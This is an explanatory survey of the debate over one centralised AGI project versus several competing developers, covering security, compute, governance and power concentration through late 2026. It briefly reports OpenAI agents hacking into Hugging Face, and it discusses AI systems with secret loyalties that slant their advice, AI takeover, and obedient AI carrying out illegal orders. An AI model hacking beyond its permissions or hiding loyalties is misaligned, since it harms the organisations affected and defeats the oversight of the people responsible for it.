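# A single national or international AGI project and the concentration of power

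## What a single AGI project would be, and how close the world is to one

In a single AGI project, only one organisation is allowed to build the most advanced artificial intelligence, whether in one country, an alliance or the whole world. The organisation could be a government programme, a company, or a body that several states own. People usually compare the idea to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Supporters hope that a single project would end a race in which rival developers cut corners on safety, and that it could guard a dangerous technology better than several firms can. Critics fear that it would give a few people so much power that no one could later take it back.

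### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Some writers define it more strictly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), for example, uses the term for AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. A US executive order of 29 September 2026, however, directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Researchers mostly still use "superintelligence" in the narrower sense.

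Frontier development means training the most capable AI models of the day, which is hard to define in law because the frontier keeps moving. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a fixed threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in training. As Hastings-Woodhouse recounts, companies above that threshold had to tell the government their plans and share safety test results until the order was reversed in January 2025. A law that reserved frontier development for one project would also need a threshold, but a fixed one would cover more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper.

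Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. A single AGI project would therefore stay the only one with its model only as long as nobody stole the weights. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that developers may be unable to keep weights from a determined state without government help. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin says he thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. If so, it has fuller access to those models than the US government does.

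Power concentration means that a small group gains control over others, who can no longer check or reverse it. It differs from AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control against the wishes of all humans. A project could reduce the risk of AI takeover but increase the risk of power concentration, since AI that obeys its owners perfectly would be very useful to owners who wanted to seize power.

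### Number, ownership and secrecy

Debates about "a Manhattan Project for AI" often combine three independent questions: how many projects there should be, who should own them, and how much they should keep secret.

"One project" usually means one per country or bloc. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, compares one Western project with several and assumes throughout that China has its own. Merging all the American developers would therefore create a domestic monopoly that still had a foreign rival. Only a worldwide project would remove that rival too, and it would require a treaty or one side's victory over the other.

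A single AGI project could be a private company that no state owns. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), describes versions of his scheme with one lead company (OGI-1) and with several (OGI-N). In OGI-1, a listed American corporation sells shares to people and governments around the world. The US government might help it gain a big lead by subsidizing it, limiting its competitors' access to advanced chips, and waiving antitrust law so that it could buy them. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company or several would be better.

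The owners of a project do not necessarily control it. In Bostrom's example, different classes of shares carry one, ten or a thousand votes each, so a very large number of people could share the profits while a few founders kept most of the control. He would prefer both to be widely spread. A government can also gain control of a company without buying it. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts for the national defence and lets the president control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. A president who used it to claim the necessary computing power could in effect ban frontier training outside a government project, even if every AI company remained privately owned. She notes that lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the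 courts.

Government control through contracts, legal orders or partial shareholdings is called "soft" nationalisation. It is being debated in Washington. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) attacked Trump's supporters in July for giving the federal government ownership stakes in private companies. But a government can be deeply involved without merging developers. As Forethought observes, it can work with several at once through defence contracts and public-private partnerships.

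Projects also differ in how secret they are. The Manhattan Project was extremely secret. According to Bostrom, only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and even they learned little about it. Vice President Harry Truman did not find out until Franklin Roosevelt died and he became president. A state project could be far more open than that, and a private one could be just as secret. It also matters what a project hides, because hiding model weights protects them from theft, while hiding what the models can do also keeps that information from the people who are supposed to supervise the project. Even people who want the strictest protection for weights can want the public to know what the models can do, and Forethought lists broad transparency about capabilities and risks among the features that a single project could have.

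### The forms on offer

Four designs recur in the debate.

In a Manhattan-style programme, one government funds, directs and guards a crash effort, bringing in scientists and companies as it needs them. It aims to reach AGI before a rival state does, and keeps the work secret for that reason.

The state could create a nationalised company by taking over one or more existing AI firms, including their staff, chips and models. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) urged this in October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. In a follow-up three days later, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he insisted that he meant expropriation and would never support a bailout for the owners.

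A CERN-like body would be a laboratory that several states fund and govern together, as European states have done for particle physics at CERN. Its members would share the research. Much of the idea's appeal comes from CERN's practice of publishing its results.

In a commercial consortium of states, governments hold shares in one enterprise that sells a service. The precedent is Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Its members had votes roughly in proportion to their stakes.

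These names carry historical associations, some of which fit AI poorly. Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The text of the best-known official proposal contains less than the analogy implies.

### The Commission's "Manhattan Project-like program"

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, submitted its annual report on 19 November 2024. The first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to racing to AGI and acquiring it. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

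The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) defines AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second half of that definition comes close to superintelligence, so a programme that took it literally would have to continue well after building AI that could do a skilled professional's job.

The Commission proposed more modest means. It asked Congress to let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to fund them. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX Rating", the top grade in a system that makes suppliers fill certain government orders before all others. The recommendation refers to companies in the plural and does not call for state ownership or mention secrecy. As written, it describes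 a large procurement programme that several competing firms could share, which differs from what most readers imagine when they hear "Manhattan Project". It could still have been a first step towards such a project, because a government that pays for most of an industry's work and decides who gets chips first can later choose a single firm.

Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February. It reported that politicians of both parties wanted to outcompete China at the time, and that neither the Trump administration nor Congress intended to regulate AI much. The position on regulation has changed a great deal since then.

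### Where things stand in December 2026

No single AGI project exists. Several private companies lead, the distance between them is small, and none has much that the others lack. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI #195*, reported new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 19 November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra equalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI, an index of general capability, and trailed it by three points on another index from the firm Artificial Analysis. Two weeks later, in *AI #197*, Zvi judged that Astra was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and he was still doing most of his work with Claude Opus 5.5, an older Anthropic model.

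Governments seem to be running no frontier AI project of their own. Bostrom wrote in 2025 that no national government or international organisation was publicly known to be doing so, and nothing in the press up to early December 2026 appears to have changed that. The Genesis Mission, the American programme that officials most often compare to the Manhattan Project, consists of 278 science projects under the Department of Energy. According to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), it is not an attempt to train a bigger chatbot. A secret programme is possible, and Truman's ignorance of the Manhattan Project shows how well a state can hide one. But a programme that rivalled the leading companies would need enormous numbers of chips and many of the same few researchers, and somebody would probably notice that they were missing.

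What the US government has done is to bargain with the companies as a group. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories, whom Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists, were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Each company promised four layers of control:

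- It monitors its models during training and deployment, above all for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keeps them from hacking into systems.
- An internal team verifies that the monitoring works and gets problems fixed.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports of both and sees that the company acts on them.

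Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Business Standard adds that it is not a new law, has no common, government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method. A company that broke the accord would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but the document sets no penalty. The text allows for its measures to become law later, and the White House's new Super Intelligence Force has since given the developers until 31 December to hire their auditors.

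The accord assumes several developers, each with its own board and auditor, who meet to agree on standards. The bills now before Congress also assume several developers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three that would put a new regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, which in their view only formalises what the Trump administration already does. Another, the draft SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. So the American state has already moved a long way towards controlling frontier AI without reducing the number of developers.

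Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of November 2026, which makes a sudden change of course by statute less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the margins on 1 December at no less than 259 to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate; Wiblin gives a more cautious House figure of at least 250. From January, Democrats will chair the committees that can subpoena officials and executives, and they have promised to use that power often. Their power to legislate is smaller. On the December count, they are four senators short of the 60 votes a bill generally needs to get past a filibuster, and eleven senators and about thirty representatives short of the 67 and 290 needed to override a presidential veto. Trump therefore needs Democratic votes to get a law or a budget for a national project, but Democrats cannot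 easily forbid him to build one with the powers and money he already has.

The world might end up with a single project without anyone choosing it. One common argument is that training will become too expensive for more than one developer. Forethought replies that rising costs would reduce the number of developers, but would leave a single developer only if revenue failed to keep up. If a frontier model costs C to train and the whole market brings in R, two projects that split the market evenly earn R/2 each, and both can continue as long as R is more than 2C. The close contest of late 2026 is consistent with Forethought's reply but does not prove it. Forethought's researchers worry more that a company whose AI took over AI research might improve its models so fast that competitors never caught up, making it the single project in practice. They think governments could prevent this, for instance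 by making the leader sell access to models nearly as good as its best.

At present, a developer that misbehaves has competitors with the skill to notice and a reason to report it, and customers and the government can switch to another developer. A single project would remove those checks, leaving only formal safeguards such as a charter, a board, auditors, a legislature and the courts. Forethought calls these safeguards "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and policy is easier to reverse. The people bound by the rules would also have better advice, forecasts and cyber weapons than the people enforcing them. If the project's leaders decided to ignore a limit on their power, it is unclear who could stop them, or how.

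## The case for one national project

Most people who want a single national project accept that it would concentrate power. They think superintelligence will do that whoever builds it, and they would rather have it controlled by a constitutional government than by a chief executive. Two texts make this case at length. One is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. The other is *America's Superintelligence Project*, by Harris and Harris (2025) of the firm Gladstone AI, who spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, special forces veterans and researchers at the leading AI companies. They leave the legal form of a project open and focus on what it would need to work.

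### Why Aschenbrenner expects the state to step in

Aschenbrenner predicts in *IV. The Project*, a section of *Situational Awareness*, that some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028, and he says this prediction is his main claim. He thinks AI will keep improving in visible leaps until a frightening demonstration, such as a model that helps a novice make a bioweapon or hacks critical systems on its own, convinces officials that superintelligence is close. He expects them to then see it as a military technology in which a lead of a few months could be decisive, and he thinks no government would leave that technology to a startup.

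He expects the government to move late and then very fast. He compares this to March 2020, when Congress went within weeks from ignoring Covid to spending more than a tenth of GDP on it. The atomic bomb project also began slowly. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research. The full-scale effort started in December 1941, months after the British concluded that a bomb was inevitable.

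The project he describes need not involve nationalisation. The AI companies would merge, "more-or-less voluntarily", into a joint venture with the big cloud providers and the government. The government would deal with the venture much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. After the dangerous period, the companies could sell civilian products again, as Boeing used what it had learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner.

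The political half of this forecast has done badly so far. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his predictions as of May 2026, found that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track. But AI companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for a project. Then in July, OpenAI agents hacked into the company Hugging Face, which was close to the kind of shock he had in mind. The president responded with the White House accord, as Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) recounts. His deadline for the forecast has not passed, but a government can evidently be alarmed and still choose to deal with several companies.

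*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner on the forum LessWrong, compares AI with electricity, aerospace and the Internet. One commenter defends Aschenbrenner, arguing that those industries had no choke point, whereas frontier AI needs enormous computing clusters, much as a bomb needs enriched uranium. Such a choke point makes a state monopoly feasible, but it doesn't show that a government would want one.

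### No domestic rival to outrun

Aschenbrenner's first complaint about private developers is that they compete. When AI starts to improve AI, each company will have reason to hurry, and some will neglect safety. If the leading country wants to "spend some of our lead" on making its systems safe, every company has to agree to wait, whereas a single project could decide to wait on its own.

Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation could do the same job, because the situation might change every week. Suppose the tests of a new model look ambiguous, and its developers want to delay the next training run by three months. Then intelligence arrives that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. He thinks someone with authority over the whole effort has to decide whether to delay, and that a safety standard written years earlier would be little help.

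Events in 2026 lend this some support. After the Hugging Face incident, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the industry to "pace the frontier", and several company heads agreed. Townhall reports that the industry also petitioned for an exemption from antitrust law, which Townhall calls dubious. A merged project could slow down without either the letter or the exemption, but it would still have a Chinese rival, so it might not slow down at all. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralise, wants any such project to keep the option of abandoning a fast race to AGI.

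### Stronger security

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone justifies a government project. If China steals the model weights, the United States loses its lead and American caution loses its value, because everyone's safety then depends on how careful China is. Like RAND, he doubts that companies could prevent the theft without the government's help. Adequate protection would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff, work in sealed government facilities and physical defence of the data centres.

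A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two security flaws at the company. He said that one gave access to the weights of its best model, that the other would have let any employee copy weights out undetected, and that the company left both unfixed for months. A project would have to control people as well as files. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single new idea could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an idea to another in ten minutes. The report also describes how Chinese authorities put pressure on people through relatives in China, but strict vetting would exclude some of the project's best staff. A senior researcher at one leading company said that well over half of its researchers were foreign-born.

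Sabotage looks cheaper than theft. Harris and Harris toured a data centre with former special forces operators, one of whom judged that an attack costing about $20,000 could destroy a key component. The facility's security lead thought repairs would take at least six months. The building had cost about $2 billion, and defending against such an attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Sabotage can also lead to theft, because a project that loses its secure data centre mid-race may have to continue in a less secure one.

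Harris and Harris conclude that defence alone would fail, and that a national project would have to disrupt Chinese AI projects from its first day. They accept that this risks escalation, but argue that China would retaliate against a private company close to superintelligence anyway.

Most of the sources are anonymous and much of the technical evidence is redacted, so it is hard to know how much of this to believe. Outsiders cannot check the claim that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier company, for example. The recommendations would also work nearly as well with several developers as with one. Harris and Harris want the National Security Agency to work directly with all the frontier companies, and they say many of their measures could begin without a national project. Their evidence supports government help with security more strongly than it supports merging the companies.

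### Pooled computing power, and what it would cost

American developers each hold a share of the country's AI chips. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates what would happen if the government put most of these chips into one project and spent on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year, equivalent to about $122 billion in 2025. NASA cost 0.8% at the height of Apollo, or about $244 billion.

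One estimate assumes that a national project spends $244 billion a year for three years, four fifths of it on hardware, and that computing per dollar improves by 30% a year. A 100-day training run at 40% utilisation would then use about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. The other estimate extends the trend in Nvidia's American sales, which gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s (the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024) and about 3 × 10^29 operations. The final estimate is 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says the same amount is possible by 2030 without any national project.

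Berg and Ho estimate the total gain at about two years. About one of those years would come from merging existing chips, because this would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power. The cluster would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but they think gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it. They warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. Large training runs also depend on smaller trial runs, which take time regardless of funding.

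Money is a smaller obstacle than the comparison with the 1940s suggests. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026, using Financial Times figures, that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. That is six times the Manhattan Project's peak in today's terms, although much of it pays for serving customers and for ordinary cloud computing. Developers have promised the existing state effort, the Genesis Mission, $2.4 billion of computing, according to Townhall, which is a third of 1% of the four companies' planned capital spending for the year.

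So the government would mostly be taking control of money that private investors already spend. Harris and Harris doubt that the government could fund the whole project, since the big cloud companies' expected spending in 2025 equalled almost a fifth of the federal discretionary budget. They suggest that investors keep the profits from any model the project can safely sell, while the government pays for security, research on controlling AI, and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

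### Public accountability

The argument most relevant to power concentration concerns who would command a superintelligence. Aschenbrenner compares a company with superintelligence to a company with nuclear weapons. The American military could already seize power if it wanted to, but he argues that centuries-old laws, courts and habits prevent it, including officers' habit of refusing illegal orders. Nobody tries to restrain the military by giving private companies their own nuclear arsenals. By contrast, he writes that the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably referring to OpenAI's nonprofit board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had him back within days.

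He doesn't want to repeat the secrecy of the 1940s and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. People with very different politics share his distrust of the companies. Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs cannot be trusted with, and Altman himself has said that AGI might be better as a government project.

A footnote in Aschenbrenner's own text reveals a gap in the comparison with the military. He observes that a chief executive planning a coup would not need his employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. The same would be true of a president or a project director. Obedient AI systems would carry out illegal orders that a military officer could refuse, so the state might lose one of its old safeguards just as it acquired its most powerful weapon.

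Harris and Harris see this danger clearly. They write that a political appointee on a four-year term might come to wield more power than any leader in history. They want checks in place before anyone needs them:

- Several leaders, responsible separately for strategy, security and control of the AI, would have to approve major decisions.
- Overseers would talk directly to the researchers, who would have a duty to report problems and legal protection when they did.
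- Nobody could use a highly persuasive model alone.
- The project would test whether people in the chain of command were under duress or foreign influence.

Harris and Harris take the command of nuclear weapons as their model, but they point out where it fails. The operator of a nuclear weapon chooses little more than a target and whether to launch, while someone instructing a superintelligence can ask for almost anything. The project would therefore need a way to approve the instructions themselves. Harris and Harris leave open how many people should sign off on an instruction and who should test it.

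### Fewer chances of building a misaligned system

The last argument is that fewer projects are safer if one misaligned system is enough for catastrophe, because each project is another chance to build one. Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, one of which might destroy the civilisation that draws it. In this argument, each AGI project is a draw.

Suppose each project has an independent chance p of disaster. The chance that at least one of n projects ends in disaster is then 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 5%, the chance is 5% with one project and about 23% with five. A national project would leave the Chinese one in place, so it is fairer to compare two projects with six, for which the chances are about 10% and 26%.

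The projects' risks are probably not independent, however. Developers use similar chips and training methods, read the same papers and hire each other's staff. If a method that all of them rely on has a hidden flaw, they may all fail together. If all the risk is shared in this way, five projects are no more dangerous than one. Suppose that a shared flaw has a 3% chance of ruining every project, and that separate mistakes bring each project's total risk to 5%. The chance that at least one of five projects fails is then about 13%.

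The number of organisations may also be the wrong thing to count, because one project that trained five generations of superhuman AI would take the risk five times. Merging could lower p if the project took more care without domestic rivals, or raise it if the project moved faster or lost the outsiders who would have noticed its mistakes. On the first set of assumptions, a merger reduces the danger only if the merged project's risk stays below 23%, and on the second, only if it stays below 13%.

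The 5% figure is only an illustration. Alignment researchers told Harris and Harris that they typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence between 10% and 80%. If five independent projects each had a 30% chance, there would be an 83% chance that at least one would lose control. A single project would still have a 30% chance, and at those odds stopping would make more sense than merging.

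### Would it be slow and badly run?

The usual practical objection is that a merged project would waste its advantages. Progress in AI depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and how to find faults in a training run. When several companies compete, the best-managed one moves ahead and the others copy it. A single project has one management, perhaps chosen for political reasons, and if it backs the wrong research idea, nobody else is trying the right one. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* also argues that AI needs a large network of firms more than secluded groups of scientists.

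Supporters concede much of this. Aschenbrenner says he is not confident that a government project would be competent, only that leaving superintelligence to startups is worse. Harris and Harris consulted energy, defence and security specialists, some of them inside the government, and most thought the government would manage such a project badly from day to day. Harris and Harris therefore propose that the companies do the technical work while a department, probably Energy, supervises the project and monitors security, control and the chain of command.

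The extra computing power also leaves room for error. A project with four times the leading company's chips could waste three quarters of them and still match the company's computing power. But a badly run project might also waste its researchers, and would then lose the lead over China that was supposed to give it time for safety. Leaving the work to the companies would reduce that risk, but their executives would then know far more about the AI than the officials supervising them. Aschenbrenner wanted a government project largely because he did not trust executives with that much power.

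## The case for several competing projects

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar would rather divide that power than choose who should hold it. Their Forethought note, published in December 2024 and revised in March 2025, compares one Western project with several. Their best guess is that merging the developers would do more harm than good, because the merged project would be much stronger than any of its parts and fewer people would be able to restrain it.

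### How a merger would concentrate power

A merged project would take over its former rivals' chips, researchers and money, and no competitors would be left to expose its misconduct. Competitors might, for example, catch a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve a particular person or group. A system with a secret loyalty might give a minister sound advice on most subjects but slightly slanted advice wherever its maker's interests were at stake. After a merger, most people able to detect this would work for the maker.

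Davidson and Hadshar concede in a footnote that competition could also make a secret loyalty easier to install, because a chief executive in a fierce race has an excuse for skipping internal checks. Competitors can also examine only the models they can access. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR said the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

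Merging would also remove the commercial reason to sell good models to outsiders. A company with rivals has to offer its best models, or something close to them, or customers will go elsewhere. A single project could keep its best models to itself without losing customers to a rival. If it did, courts, newspapers and opposition parties would have to deal with the project while using much weaker AI than it had. Davidson and Hadshar think access to the best models would matter far more than access to chatbots does today, because they expect future systems to greatly increase what people can do with their lives.

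Even competing companies restrict access to some models. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, only to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Anthropic makes organisations apply for Mythos 5.2. But it sells Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, to every paying subscriber, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports. So commercial pressure has led Anthropic to sell most of the model's abilities widely, though it restricts the most dangerous ones. A single project could do the same, but it could also restrict much more without losing customers to a competitor.

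Finally, a merger would make the project and the government less independent of each other. Davidson and Hadshar expect every frontier developer to work closely with the US government, but the president and his officials have limited time and can be more deeply involved in one project than in several. A coup would be easier because the project would gain access to the state's other resources and the state would lose suppliers that could refuse its requests.

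A well-written charter could undo some of this. It could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, limit how the project makes money, and forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But Forethought's objection that policy is easier to reverse than competition applies to all of these rules. A company with rivals loses money if it stops selling its best model, whoever is in office, whereas a single project that stops selling only breaks a rule, which someone must then enforce against the most powerful organisation in the country. Competition depends on policy too, including antitrust law and access to chips. A government can end competition by forcing a merger, but that would be hard to do quietly.

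### The verdict, and a calculation

Davidson and Hadshar conclude in the note that it is "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad. Their best guess is "probably net bad", but they are very uncertain about it. They do say that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good.

Their guess assumes that a merger would bring only small benefits. They doubt it would do much to slow the race with China or protect model weights, and they put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates. They list several ways they could be wrong. For example, regulators might fail to restrain competing companies, or someone might design effective checks on a single project. They also think that how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than the number of projects. Both need a competent government to go well, so a country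 that would run a single project badly would probably also regulate several badly.

They haven't modelled the trade-off between takeover and dictatorship, but invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose that a single project would cut the chance of AI takeover by 3 percentage points and raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 5 points. The project would be worth having only if a dictatorship were less than 60% as bad as a takeover, because 3 / 5 = 0.6.

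Some people will put *d* well below that threshold, because a takeover might kill everyone, while a dictator would probably leave most people alive. Davidson and Hadshar think a permanent dictatorship could lose much of the future's value, since humanity would no longer explore different ways of living and reflect on them together. But changing the estimated 3-point cut in takeover risk can matter as much as changing *d*. If a merger cut the risk by only half a point, the threshold would fall to 10%. If someone puts takeover risk at 50% and thinks a merger would remove a fifth of it, the cut is 10 points, and they should accept the merger unless dictatorship is at least twice as bad as takeover.

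The higher the risk of AI takeover, the less a merger adds to the overall chance of dictatorship. A dictator can use AI to hold power only if humans still control the AI. If a merger would add 10 percentage points to the chance of dictatorship when humans keep control, and there is a 50% chance that they do, it adds only about 5 points overall. So two people could agree about how power corrupts and still disagree about merging because one is more worried about alignment.

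### The market-liberal version

Adam Thierer opposes government control of AI for more traditional reasons. His *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the R Street Institute in June 2026, responds to Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted the government to own half of the large AI companies, and to reports that the Trump administration had discussed acquiring shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Thierer rejects "soft" nationalisation, in which he includes profit-sharing, as firmly as outright ownership.

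His economic argument is that markets reveal things officials cannot know in advance. A few years ago, the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI companies, and he doubts a planner would have picked them. If officials chose which companies and methods to support, he expects developers would put their effort into pleasing politicians. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American air routes and fares. Kahn concluded that the airlines had captured the board so thoroughly that it should be abolished.

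Thierer also fears that a government with a stake in an AI company could threaten free speech by influencing the output of the company's models. He points out that the Trump administration has already used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, and that the administration could put similar pressure on an AI company over content.

The historical examples support a narrower claim than the one at issue here. Captured regulators gave Americans expensive flights and dull television, but someone who fears superintelligence might gladly accept less innovation in return for more safety. Thierer is also mainly concerned with who owns AI, whereas Davidson and Hadshar are concerned with how many projects there are. They suggest that a central body might have to approve the training of much more capable models, while Thierer counts licensing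 and long reviews among the harms of nationalisation. Thierer also says the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage. The government didn't own those broadcasters, so his example is a problem for anyone who relies on private competition.

### How close the leading companies are

The case for several projects assumes that competition will continue and that there is enough of it to matter. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, describes the frontier as a "two-horse race". He puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at about $750 billion, sums that few newcomers could match. Davidson and Hadshar accept that merging two companies adds less to the concentration of power if those two would hold most of it anyway. Having two companies also means having two groups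 that might try to seize power, though each would be weaker than a monopolist. Still, two companies can expose each other and take each other's customers.

The race looks less like a contest between two companies on measures other than the ECI, where Parekh puts Anthropic and OpenAI level at about 174. Artificial Analysis gave Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60 points on its own index, five behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Fable's lead depends on how much computing a customer pays for. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that the leaders tie at 62 if Fable runs one setting below its maximum. In the week to 15 November, users who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them ranked Google first, Meta second and Anthropic third, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). OpenAI, whose new models were not out yet, had no model in the top ten.

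Epoch AI, which publishes the ECI, has measured how long models hold the lead. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between then and June 2026, 17 other models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Some of those changes in the lead were too small to be statistically significant. The median also counts each model separately, even when consecutive leaders come from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 led one after the other, which kept OpenAI in the lead for 194 days.

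Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index when it came out, to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, though Fable was still ahead on software engineering. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead is worth roughly seven weeks. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI. Each of the leading companies therefore has a competitor within weeks of it now, but if the American companies merged today, the new project's nearest competitor would be months behind.

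### Whether one could pull ahead

These figures come from a period when people still did most of the research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Once AI can replace researchers, a small lead might grow very quickly. Suppose, to invent another number, that automation makes research ten times faster and that one company achieves this seven weeks before the next. In those seven weeks it makes 70 weeks of ordinary progress. At the recent rate, that is a lead of about 19 points on the ECI, more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

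There are signs that this process has begun. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR saw no clear bottleneck to progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months and considered the risk of further acceleration significant, though it warned that it might have missed some. If scores from September and November are comparable, the top ECI score rose by eight points in under three months, while the old trend predicted a rise of about three points. Anthropic and OpenAI both made that jump, so faster progress hasn't yet put either company clearly ahead of the other.

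Public scores may also miss a lead that a company keeps to itself. Parekh describes an unreleased OpenAI model that, by OpenAI's own measure, predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic may have a similar model, but each company calculates this measure on its own data, so outsiders can't compare the two models.

Forethought suggests making a runaway leader sell access to models nearly as good as its best, and letting outsiders oversee how it trains and uses its models. The government could also make the leader sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. Effective computing power accounts for better methods as well as more chips. Davidson and Hadshar think these policies could make total dominance very unlikely if governments implement them well, though the leader would still be hugely powerful.

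But these are policies too, and a government could reverse them just as it could reverse a single project's charter. If competition survives only because the law holds back the leader, it loses some of its advantage over a regulated monopoly. The remaining advantage is mostly that regulators could impose the limits while the leader was only weeks ahead, and that its competitors would still be there and have a motive to report violations.

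### Collusion and a shared patron

Competing companies could also collude. If the industry got the antitrust exemption it wants, companies could agree to delay a dangerous training run, which might be very valuable, but they could also agree to withhold good models or keep quiet about each other's misconduct. Such a cartel would be unstable, since any member could profit by breaking the agreement. It would also face competition from developers who publish their models' weights. Epoch AI finds that the best of these open models have been only about four months behind the closed ones in 2026, so the cartel could not deprive outsiders of much unless it kept open developers from catching up.

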